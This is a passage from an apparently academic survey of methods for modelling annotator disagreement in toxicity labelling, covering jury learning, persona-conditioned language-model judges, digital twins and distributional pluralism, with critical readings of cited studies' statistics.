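Researchers have since changed most parts of the prediction step. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups jury learning with other models that represent annotators by embeddings. These models can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. A later one, AART (2024), adds training constraints to make the embeddings more robust and fair. Another, from 2025, generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each annotator, so it does not have to store an embedding for everyone.

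The more important finding for jury learning is that demographics barely improved a model's predictions about annotators in its training data when it also had a number identifying each one. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the ratings of 2,614 annotators on five tasks, such as judging how offensive or polite a text is. Along with the text, the model received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identification number, or both. Demographics alone improved its predictions of how these annotators would rate new texts, but the identification number alone improved them much more.

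The researchers then tested the model on annotators whose labels were not in its training data. For these annotators, adding demographics to the text hardly improved its predictions. The earlier gain had come mainly from annotators with a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test shared. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. For annotators with common combinations, demographics brought no consistent gain. The model had learned how particular people rate, but little about how age or race affects ratings.

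The same thing may have happened in jury learning. Its group-only version reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, but it used seven characteristics of each annotator, and some combinations must have been rare enough to identify individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues never tested a version with identities but no demographics, so it is unclear whether the group data added anything to the full model. However, a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than identities did.

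According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team in the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible and asked it to predict the next one. The earlier labels greatly improved the predictions, while demographics had a negligible effect. The second-placed team used just ten earlier labels per annotator (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). In principle, a developer could use this method to add a new evaluator who has labelled only ten items, without any retraining. The competition did not test that, since all the annotators in its test data had also appeared in the training data.

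The entrants' improvement over a trivial method, always predicting the most common label, varied greatly between datasets. In one dataset, 506 annotators had judged whether replies were ironic. The trivial method was wrong 31.6% of the time and the winner 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than the trivial method. On VariErr, the sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the trivial method. The leading systems there used the annotators' written reasons, which a toxicity dataset would rarely contain.

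Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, kept demographics but changed how the model uses them. Their system, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. It selects two or three of them for each prediction, based on the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, so different experts can specialise in different patterns of judgment. The researchers compared DEM-MoE with their own reimplementation of jury learning on five datasets, including the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used. On the toxicity dataset, DEM-MoE predicted individual ratings better than every other model in every demographic group. Jury learning did much worse on that dataset, though it was often among the second-best models on the others.

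One likely reason is that only 40% of the annotators in the toxicity test data also appeared in the training data, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets. A model that relies on information about individual annotators would lose the most accuracy from this. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, DEM-MoE did about as well on the toxicity data as the other leading models. Better predictions of individuals therefore do not always produce a noticeably better verdict.

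A model that learns from every annotator also learns from people who clicked at random to get paid. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that estimates how competent each annotator is and infers a separate label for each subpopulation. This gives careless answers less weight but preserves consistent differences between groups. Models that learn from disagreement predicted more accurately when trained on these labels. But a single label per group still hides disagreement within the group, which jury learning was designed to show.

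Gordon and colleagues suggested that future systems might find different "voices" in a dataset without any demographic information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) explores this by grouping annotators according to how much they agree with each other, and compares models of these clusters with models of individuals. A practitioner could then give jury seats to a cluster of strict raters and a cluster of lenient ones, though it might be harder to explain to the public whom those clusters represent.

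### Fidelity for people with recorded labels

The fidelity premise is partly true for people who have already labelled similar items. Models given a person's earlier labels usually predict that person's judgments better than models that make the same prediction for everyone, and jury learning does this about equally well for several demographic groups. The irony results show that the advantage of using earlier labels can be very small.

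Even a perfect model of an annotator's settled opinion would miss some of their recorded ratings, because annotators are not always consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Part of jury learning's error of 0.61 must therefore come from the annotators, but it is hard to know how much without repeat ratings of the same comments.

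The labels used to model a person also have to be that person's own. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) report that telling a model which annotator it was predicting raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) from 68.6 to 77.6 on a set of tweets about Brexit. Models trained on labels that a language model had generated from descriptions of the annotators were worse at predicting the real people.

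When a practitioner reserves a seat for a conservative woman, the program fills it with one of the conservative women who happened to label the dataset. It may predict her ratings well even if she is untypical of conservative women and so represents them poorly. Demographics failed to predict new annotators' ratings, which suggests that untypical people are common.

Modelling annotators accurately also does not make a judgment less partial. A perfect model of the townspeople would rate the innkeeper's comment 0, as they did, and jury learning can add travellers to the jury only if some travellers labelled comments for the dataset.

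## Judges given a persona

A developer can use a persona to include travellers on a jury even if no traveller ever labelled a comment. The developer writes "a harvest worker who moves from town to town" into a language model's prompt and gets a rating of the innkeeper's comment within seconds. But a developer who resorts to a persona usually has no real ratings from the people it represents to compare with the model's.

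### From a list of facts to a life history

Developers make a model judge as somebody else in four main ways. The simplest is to list demographic facts. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, gave three commercial models each mock juror's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education. (In an earlier trial they had let the models invent the jurors, and one model supplied Michael Scott, the office manager from a television comedy.)

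A biography adds an occupation, a history or an outlook to a persona. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi and Mackenzie, 2026) uses characters from PersonaHub, a collection of invented people. One is a single parent who campaigns for education reform, and another designs fashionable nightclubs.

A developer can also give the model a real person's records. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt and call the result a digital twin. An earlier project they describe built its twins from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people.

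Unlike these three methods, which change only the prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the answers of a person or group until it tends to reproduce them. Orlikowski and colleagues modelled individual annotators this way. Fine-tuning needs recorded answers, so it can't supply the missing travellers.

### Two jurors and one confession

Harrington and Stillwell vary the juror's persona in a prompt about George and William, who are on trial together for robbery. George has told the police, "Me and [blank] committed the robbery," and the juror believes him. The juror rates from 0 to 10 how much the statement raises the likelihood of a guilty verdict against William.

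The prompt tells the model that it is a simulator of federal jurors, describes the case, lists the juror's five characteristics, and asks for a score with a one-sentence explanation. Only the characteristics change from juror to juror. One juror is an Asian woman, a Democrat with a bachelor's degree and an income over $100,000. Another is a White man, also a Democrat, with a graduate degree and an income below $25,000.

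Claude Sonnet 4 gave both the woman and the man a 2. The explanation for the woman was that someone with higher education would need more concrete evidence. The explanation for the man was based on his "legal education", although his profile included nothing about law, and on doubt about whether one defendant's statement should count against another.

The two explanations give different reasons for the same judgment, so anyone who read only the explanations could easily have taken them for two independent opinions. Claude's judgment was nearly the same for every persona. For this confession and a similarly vague one, its average score at each level of education was between 1.73 and 1.98, while the averages for real people were between 5.82 and 6.79.

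### Averages, spread and individuals

A simulated evaluator can be faithful to the average answer of a group, the spread of answers within the group, or the answer of a particular person.

Suppose four harvest workers rate a joke about travellers 0, 1, 3 and 4. If a model predicts 2 for each of them, it matches the group's average but shows no disagreement, and its individual predictions are off by an average of 1.5 points. If it predicts 4, 3, 1 and 0, in the same order, it matches both the average and the spread, but every individual prediction is wrong, by an average of 3 points.

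This conflict between spread and individual accuracy is general. People's answers vary partly because their profiles differ and partly because people with the same profile differ:

total variance = variance of the typical answers for each profile + average variance within a profile.

If the first part makes up a share *R*² of the total, the best predictions from the profiles have a standard deviation √*R*² times that of the real answers and correlate with them at √*R*². These predictions, which minimize squared error, are the average answers for each profile. With an *R*² of 0.192, a figure from the European survey described below, √*R*² is about 0.44, so the best predictions would have less than half the human spread. A model could restore the spread by adding random variation, but its predictions of individuals would get worse.

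Which level matters depends on the panel. Jury learning's median of means needs little more than accurate group averages. A platform that wants to report what share of evaluators objected to a comment also needs the spread of judgments. Only a seat that stands for a particular person requires the third level.

### Digital twins of 1,784 people

Peng and colleagues tested all three levels. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, with 1,784 people who had already answered the 500 questions. The researchers gave each person's twin the same questions and compared the answers on 164 preregistered outcomes.

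The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the human average about as well as the twins did. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the outcomes.

For individuals, the result depends on the measure. Accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, was 0.748. On a scale from 0 to 4 that would be an error of about one point. It sounds respectable until one compares it with simpler methods:

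| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their own lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

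A correlation of 0.197 is weak. The earlier interview project reported a much higher one, but calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements almost everybody accepts. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which is closer to what a panel needs when its members disagree about a single comment.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) points out that part of the shortfall must come from noise in people's own answers. That noise can't explain why the twins' averages were wrong, though. The choice of model doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main results and also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

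Some of the weaknesses matter particularly for judging comments. Correlations were lower on political subjects and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A panel of twins would therefore tend to be less accurate for poorer and less educated people, even if it had the right number of seats for them.

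### The typical answer for a profile

One explanation for these results is that a model given a persona answers as a typical person with that profile would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this using data from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini were each given every participant's characteristics and answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical answer for each profile from the human data.

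People's own answers correlated with the typical answer for their profile at 0.44, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's answers and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's, so the models were closer to the typical answer than real people were. The correlation with the actual person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

If a model tracked individuals only through the typical answer for their profile, its correlation with them should be roughly the product of the other two correlations. That product is 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the last two figures. The models therefore seem to have captured almost nothing about a person beyond what the profile implied.

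Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The persona's characteristics accounted for 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, but 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's answers still varied almost as much as people's (the reported figures imply about 89% of the human variance) because Gemini exaggerated the differences between profiles, so a developer who checked only the total spread would have missed the problem.

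Asking the model repeatedly does little to reproduce the disagreement among people who share a profile. Its answers for the same persona varied only 12% as much as human answers did after accounting for profiles. Suppose a panel has 12 simulated evaluators with the same persona, and real people of that description would split seven to five. The simulated evaluators will probably be almost unanimous, and the platform may conclude that people of that description mostly agree.

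The models also relied heavily on a few of the persona's characteristics, usually the ones closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential characteristic, the second most influential became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. A model given a religious persona might therefore judge a joke about religion mainly as a religious person, whatever else the description contains.

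Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by C. Wang that used the same survey. In that study, adding a country to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulation's ability to predict individuals' answers remained negligible.

### Persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whole populations of personas. The researchers wrote 1,144 personas using up to 26 kinds of characteristics, such as age, country and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They treated each persona's 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared these points with those of 2,058 real people.

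Xiao and colleagues' first measure, coverage, is the share of real people with at least one persona nearby, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Another measure, complexity, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. Humans scored 14.4, and seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. The eighth scored 22.3, but most of its personas were unlike any real person. Most models' personas also clustered more than people do. They call this persona collapse. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped, so a larger panel would not fix it.

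Models that followed the personas more closely did not produce more realistic populations. Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In the models that followed these specifications best, the high and low groups differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Psychologists describe a difference of 2 as huge. The gaps partly reflect the instructions, since the models were told what level of each trait to show and the real people were not. The personas also combined characteristics at random instead of matching the real participants. But one model, Qwen3-32B, produced separate clusters even when it received those participants' profiles.

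The same model could collapse on one task and not on another. On 131 ethical scenarios, Qwen3-4B effectively used an average of 1.20 of the five possible answers, as if 91% of personas had chosen one answer and 9% another. All its personas agreed on 17 of the scenarios. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, effectively used 4.27 of the five answers, although it had collapsed badly on the personality test. Without human answers to the scenarios, it is hard to say which model was more realistic. But a developer can't assume that a model that produces varied personalities will also produce varied moral judgments.

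### Labels with and without a persona

Giving a model a persona often makes little difference when its task is to label items. Mohtadi and Mackenzie had six models judge how well documents answered search queries, each time in one of several roles, such as an expert on the subject or a checker of evidence. The labels usually stayed close to those the same model gave without a persona. The roles mainly changed how strict the model was and how much evidence it required. Mohtadi and Mackenzie recommend using personas to test whether an evaluation is sensitive to the judge's outlook, rather than to get better labels. Their personas are roles in a task, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model can represent social groups.

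da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, did vary social characteristics. Their 24 personas combined gender, income, politics and personality, and a small vision model, Qwen3-VL:8B, used them to rate the mood of 50 city photographs on a five-point scale. Gender had no measurable effect and politics almost none. Income and personality had modest effects.

The model without a persona agreed with human ratings at least as well as the personas did, partly because personas made the ratings more extreme. Humans chose the two ends of the scale 35.3% of the time, the model without a persona 65% to 66%, and the personas 77.8%. This result comes from a single small model and a narrow task, but it shows why developers should always compare a persona with the same model's ordinary answer, since a persona that does no better adds no information to the panel.

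### How the mock jury did

Harrington and Stillwell's mock-juror study had a real person's answers to compare with each persona's. About 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service each rated one of four versions of George's confession, and the models then answered as each participant. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 2.52 points out of 10, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. On average, Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low and Gemini's 0.81 too high. GPT-4.1's were only 0.04 too low, because its large errors for individuals mostly cancelled out.

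The researchers compare these errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that the models are less reliable than real jurors. But 2.03 is the average distance between a participant's rating and the mean of all participants. A program that ignored both the juror and the confession and always gave the human mean would have the same error. All three models did worse than this, which is a damaging result, but it doesn't show that another person would have done better. If ratings roughly followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 2.9 points on average (2.03 × √2), which is more than GPT-4.1's error.

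Claude's ratings were lower than people's mostly on the two vaguest confessions. When the confession named William or implicated him more clearly, Claude's average ratings were close to people's. The main problem was probably Claude's reading of the evidence, which was much the same for every juror.

Harrington and Stillwell also found that GPT-4.1 gave a score of 9 to all 46 Black jurors who saw the confession naming William. They conclude that the model treated identity as a rule. But it also gave a 9 to everyone in that condition with a high-school diploma or an associate degree, and to everyone in two income brackets. Since so many overlapping groups got the same score, a simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave almost everybody a 9 and largely ignored the personas.

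The paper's evidence that models exaggerate group differences is also uncertain. It reports a gap of 2.29 points between Gemini's scores for White and Black jurors, compared with 0.73 among real people. Yet Gemini's average errors for the two groups were +0.73 and +0.82, which would make its gap slightly smaller than the human one.

Fine-tuning gave better results. The researchers trained an open model, Mistral-7B, on their survey, pairing each question with the average or most common human answer. They report that the model's answers to several questions became statistically consistent with the human distribution, and that errors for some demographic groups fell from 40% to below 10%. But they set aside no participants for testing, so the model may have partly memorised the answers to these four confessions. Training on average answers also does little to teach a model how people differ.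 The researchers plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and test the model properly.

### Predicting a group better than its members can

The case for using models is stronger when the aim is only to estimate a group's average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It argues that people are guessing too, even about their own group, because nobody can observe what a whole group thinks.

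If a developer averages the guesses of *k* annotators, the expected squared error is

μ² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V* / *k*.

The bias, μ, is how far the average guess is from the truth. The variance, *V*, measures how widely individual guesses scatter, and γ is the correlation between different annotators' deviations. Adding annotators reduces only the part of the scatter they don't share, so it can't remove the bias or the shared scatter.

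The developer could instead ask members of the group for their own opinions. Their answers are unbiased estimates of the group's average, but they vary widely because each one is either yes or no. Suppose 60% of the group would call a comment toxic. One member's answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always estimates 45% has a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225, about the same as the variance of the average of ten or eleven members' answers, but it wrongly implies that most of the group would not call the comment toxic. A model can therefore estimate the group's average better than several people's answers would and still give the wrong verdict on a close question.

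The researchers tested this on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate. For women, the group they analysed most closely, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions.

Amin and colleagues trace part of the human error to two biases that tend to be correlated. A man estimating women's reactions may think mainly of the women he knows, and may also apply his own tolerance for rudeness. If each bias lowers his estimate by 10 points, the estimate is 20 points too low and the squared error is 400, twice what the two biases would contribute separately. A model learns about a group mostly in its first stage of training, while how it turns that knowledge into an answer depends more on later stages, so its two biases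 may be less correlated. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but people did make larger errors about the other gender than about their own, especially women estimating men's judgments, whereas the model's error varied less.

The advantage should be greatest for broad, mixed groups. Their members disagree, so one member's opinion is a poor guide to the average, and any member's acquaintances are an unrepresentative sample. A model, by contrast, has learned from text by many kinds of members. In a cohesive group, one member's answer is already close to the average. The innkeeper's town is the extreme case because every resident answers 0, so a single resident gives the exact average and no model can improve on it.

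One might expect cohesive groups to be easy for models too. Amin and colleagues prove that the bias from misjudging a group's make-up satisfies

*b*² ≤ *H* × *D*,

where *H* is the variance between its subgroups' average judgments and *D* measures how badly the estimator has weighted those subgroups. If the subgroups agree, *H* is close to zero and so is this bias. But the proof assumes that the estimator considers only subgroups that exist. A model that has read many stereotypes about travellers, and very little by them, might base its answer on a kind of traveller who does not exist. In that case the bound no longer applies.

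The experiments provide evidence of this limit. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's error rose steadily as groups became more specific, and generally rose as they became less common. People were significantly better than most models at predicting how non-binary people's judgments of particular comments would differ from men's.

Asking models to reason before answering often made their estimates worse. They tended to stop estimating how many people would object and instead decide whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Amin and colleagues warn against applying their results to moral or political judgments without further tests.

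Their success doesn't quite show that personas work, either, because they asked models about a group rather than having them answer as one of its members. A 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, which they cite, found that models describe a group's range of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it through role-play. A developer who needs only a group's average may do better to ask a model for it directly than to simulate a panel of its members.

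### Fidelity for people without recorded labels

For people who have never labelled anything, the fidelity premise holds at best for averages, and mainly for large, well-documented groups. Even for these groups, the errors can determine a verdict. In the jury learning example, moving two seats from one group to another changed the rating by 0.10. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, as that example assumed, an error as large as the twins' average error would be about 0.35. Adding more evaluators with the same persona would not reduce it.

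The premise is weakest for the people a developer is most likely to need a persona for. The travellers are few, probably agree with one another about the innkeeper's comment, and have written little for a model to learn from. Their persona might happen to give the right answer of 4, but the developer would have to ask real travellers to find out. In Amin and colleagues' experiment, three to five people's opinions were worth as much as one model estimate, even for a group as broad as women. It would probably take fewer travellers, because they agree more.

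## Distributional pluralism: matching the spread of a population's views

A platform may not need to know how any particular person would judge a comment. It may be enough to know that 60% of a population would call it toxic and 40% would not. A developer can then try to make a model divide its answers in the same proportions. A model that does this is distributionally pluralistic with respect to that population, but it also reproduces the population's prejudices.

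### Three kinds of pluralism

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic. The reply "You're being ridiculous" can illustrate all three.

A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer at once. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) If asked whether the reply is toxic, the model would say that many people find the reply insulting and others read it as mild teasing. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

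A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request. If a developer tells it to judge as a strict moderator of a children's forum, it labels the reply toxic. Persona-conditioned judges rely on this ability.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If about 60% of that population considers a reply toxic, a model asked about it 100 times would answer "toxic" about 60 times.

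A model can gain one kind of pluralism while losing another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 with and without the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. On 434 short questions about controversial topics, the version without this training mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated a question. The assistant version usually presented both sides and did so consistently.

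Sorensen and colleagues found that assistant training also moved most of the models they tested further from people's survey answers. They suggest this happens because a model first learns to produce statements about as often as they occur in its training text, whereas later training rewards the answers that people prefer. The models they tested are now old, but the results show why a developer usually has to make a deliberate effort to match a population's views.

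### Measuring the match

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as

P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*).

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* when it represents population *g*. The right side is the share of people in *g* who give that answer. Researchers usually estimate this share from a survey, so the target is uncertain.

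One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σ |P_M(*y*) − P_H(*y*)|.

Suppose the population splits 60/40 between "toxic" and "not toxic", and the model's answers split 95/5. The distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, so 35% of the model's answers would have to change from "toxic" to "not toxic" to match the population's.

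Testing models against individual people would favour the wrong one. The 95/5 model agrees with a randomly chosen person 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). A model that matched the population perfectly would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because it would often answer "not toxic" when that person thinks the opposite. A developer who wants a match therefore has to compare the model's whole distribution of answers with the population's.

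Many studies instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is also 0 for a perfect match. In the example it is about 0.37 with base-2 logarithms and 0.31 with natural logarithms.

### Combining models of separate communities

If a developer divides a population into groups that don't overlap, the population's distribution is the average of the groups' distributions, weighted by their size:

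P_H(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_g P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*).

For example, if two-thirds of people belong to a group in which 80% would say "toxic", and one-third to a group in which 20% would, then 60% of people overall would say "toxic". A developer could therefore model each group separately and combine the results.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) does something like this with six small language models, each trained on news or social media posts with a left, centre or right leaning. Each of these "community models" writes a comment on a survey question. A larger model reads the question with one comment at a time and gives a probability for every answer, and the program takes a weighted average of the six sets of probabilities. The weights could be, for instance, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States.

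On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 14.9% on average, but by 25.8% for the United States and only 9.3% for Nigeria. With one version of Llama 2, it increased the distance for Nigeria from 0.274 for the model alone to 0.296. The community models had learned mainly from Western sources. Adding one trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%.

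A model can match the spread of views in a whole population and still predict the views of groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures still predicts 50% overall, so its total variation distance is zero for the population but 0.6 for each group.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses many more groups. For each question and country, a language model chooses relevant characteristics, such as age, gender and religion, and the program forms a group for every plausible combination. It estimates the size of each group by multiplying national percentages. If 30% of people are over 60 and 40% have a degree, it puts the share who are over 60 with a degree at 12%, even if degrees are rarer among older people. A language model then writes several perspectives for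 each group and predicts an answer distribution from each, and the program averages these distributions.

Across 28,763 combinations of question and country, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 13% to 25% compared with Modular Pluralism, depending on which model made the predictions. Where the researchers could check the groups against individual survey records, writing several perspectives per group cut the average distance for a group from 0.381 to 0.267. The distance for whole countries was lower, at 0.211, which suggests that some of the groups' errors cancelled out.

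Weighting the groups equally gave a slightly better match than weighting them by size with all four models (0.268 compared with 0.275 for one of them). Wu and colleagues found that predictions for larger groups tended to be less accurate, so weighting by size gave the worst predictions more influence. They warn that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness. Under the formula, weights should match population shares only when the prediction for each group is right. When the predictions are wrong, the best weights partly compensate for the model's errors, so a designer could not use them to justify how much say each group has.

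### Training on people's answers

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Jo instead trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the distributions of people's answers. The first dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Training minimised the cross-entropy,

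−Σ P_H(*y* | *x*) log P_M(*y* | *x*),

which is lowest when the model's distribution equals the human one. A model trained this way on the 60/40 question would be penalised for answering 95/5, although both distributions have the same majority.

Jo measured how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance), as the 2025 competition did for rating scales. Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, so the model had done more than memorize survey results.

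A simpler method is to adjust the model's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more even or more extreme. A temperature of about 7.3 would turn 95/5 into 60/40. But no temperature can change the order of the answers, so a model that put 95% on the less popular answer could get no closer than an even split. A single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the human answers.

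Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, using a larger set of surveys, and tested it on the others. Almost every combination improved the match. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. Jo concludes that the improvement depends on how closely related the topics are. Some of it may have come from the model learning to give less extreme answers to everything. Jo compared the trained model with the original at its normal temperature, and adjusting the temperature alone had already removed a good part of the error on OpinionQA.

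Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each with answers from a panel of 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. After training on a tenth of the questions, the model's average total variation distance on new ones fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. For 20% of the new questions, none of its answers matched any of the panel's.

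The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys did worse on a test of general knowledge. The one trained on *Family Feud* did better on that test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Larger models might behave differently.

The choice of model can also matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one by Cao and colleagues (2025), which also trains on survey distributions. On new questions, Cao and colleagues' method achieved a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.217 with Mistral-7B, better than the 0.292 from modelling demographic groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, its distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from telling the untrained model which country to represent.

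### Asking for the whole distribution

A developer can also prompt a model to output the percentages directly. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared this with the more common practice of simulating people one at a time, using profiles of 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey.

In the first experiment, the model either estimated how the population would divide among several reactions to a scenario, or chose a reaction separately as each of 40 participants. Across four scenarios, the most popular reaction received an average of 36% when the model estimated the distribution and 69% when it answered as individuals. The total variation distance between the two results was 0.44.

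Özkan describes this as a collapse of the simulated population, consistent with the poor spread of prompted personas. But nobody had asked real people about these scenarios, so the experiment shows only that the two methods disagree. Part of the gap could arise because the estimated distribution is too spread out.

In a comparison with real survey answers, asking for the whole distribution improved the match by 7 to 10 percentage points of total variation in three families of models. However, the standard deviation of the answers rose from 40–56% of the human figure to 126–137%. A mathematical correction that reduced the spread without moving the average brought this down to 111% and improved the match by a further 2 points. Özkan's full method then assigns answers to the simulated individuals so that each answer suits the person's profile and the answers together still match the estimated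 distribution.

The model may also have been repeating published results from its training data. Its estimate for a past national election was 0.051 from the official result, closer than the survey participants' own reports of their vote (0.095), but the result was well known before the model's training ended. Özkan also found that the model's average answer moved more when an irrelevant detail in a question was changed (1.49 points on a ten-point scale) than when a relevant one was (1.13 points). If a platform wants to know what people think of a new kind of comment, there is no published result for the model to repeat, and this evidence gives little reason to trust the model's estimate.

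### From a distribution to a decision

Even if a model matches the spread of a population's views perfectly, the platform must still decide whether to remove the comment. If 60% of people would call it toxic, the platform could draw one answer at random, so that each view prevails in proportion to its share of the population. But it would then treat two identical comments differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and Hume thought a common point of view should prevent this sort of inconsistency. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unsuitable when a system's behaviour needs tight control.

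The platform could instead follow the largest group and remove every such comment. This is consistent, but the 40% lose every time. The rule also discards most of the information the developer worked to preserve, since the 95/5 model would have led to the same decision. Matching the population more closely changes the decision only if the model would otherwise have the wrong majority.

Or the platform could decide that leaving up a toxic comment is twice as bad as removing a harmless one. It would then remove a comment whenever the share *p* of people who call it toxic is more than a third, because that is when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*. For example, it would remove a comment that 40% of people call toxic and 60% consider harmless.

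Each rule depends on a value judgment that the survey doesn't supply, such as whether a minority should sometimes get its way or how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Respondents said only whether the comment was toxic. Similarly, Sorensen and colleagues propose tests based on simulated juries in which the rule for combining the ratings is a separate choice.

### Prejudice in proportion

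Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will give a common opinion more often than a rare one, even if the common opinion is harmful. For the innkeeper's comment, with travellers as 5% of the population, a perfectly matched model gives the residents' rating of 0 in 95% of its answers. If the impartial rating is 4, a model that always gave that rating would have a total variation distance of 0.95 from the population's ratings, close to the worst possible score of 1.

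Population weights at least limit a small hateful group to its share of the population, but equal weights do not. If a developer using six equally weighted community models added another trained on a hateful forum, the new model would contribute one-seventh of the result, however few people used the forum. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe communities might seek this kind of representation.

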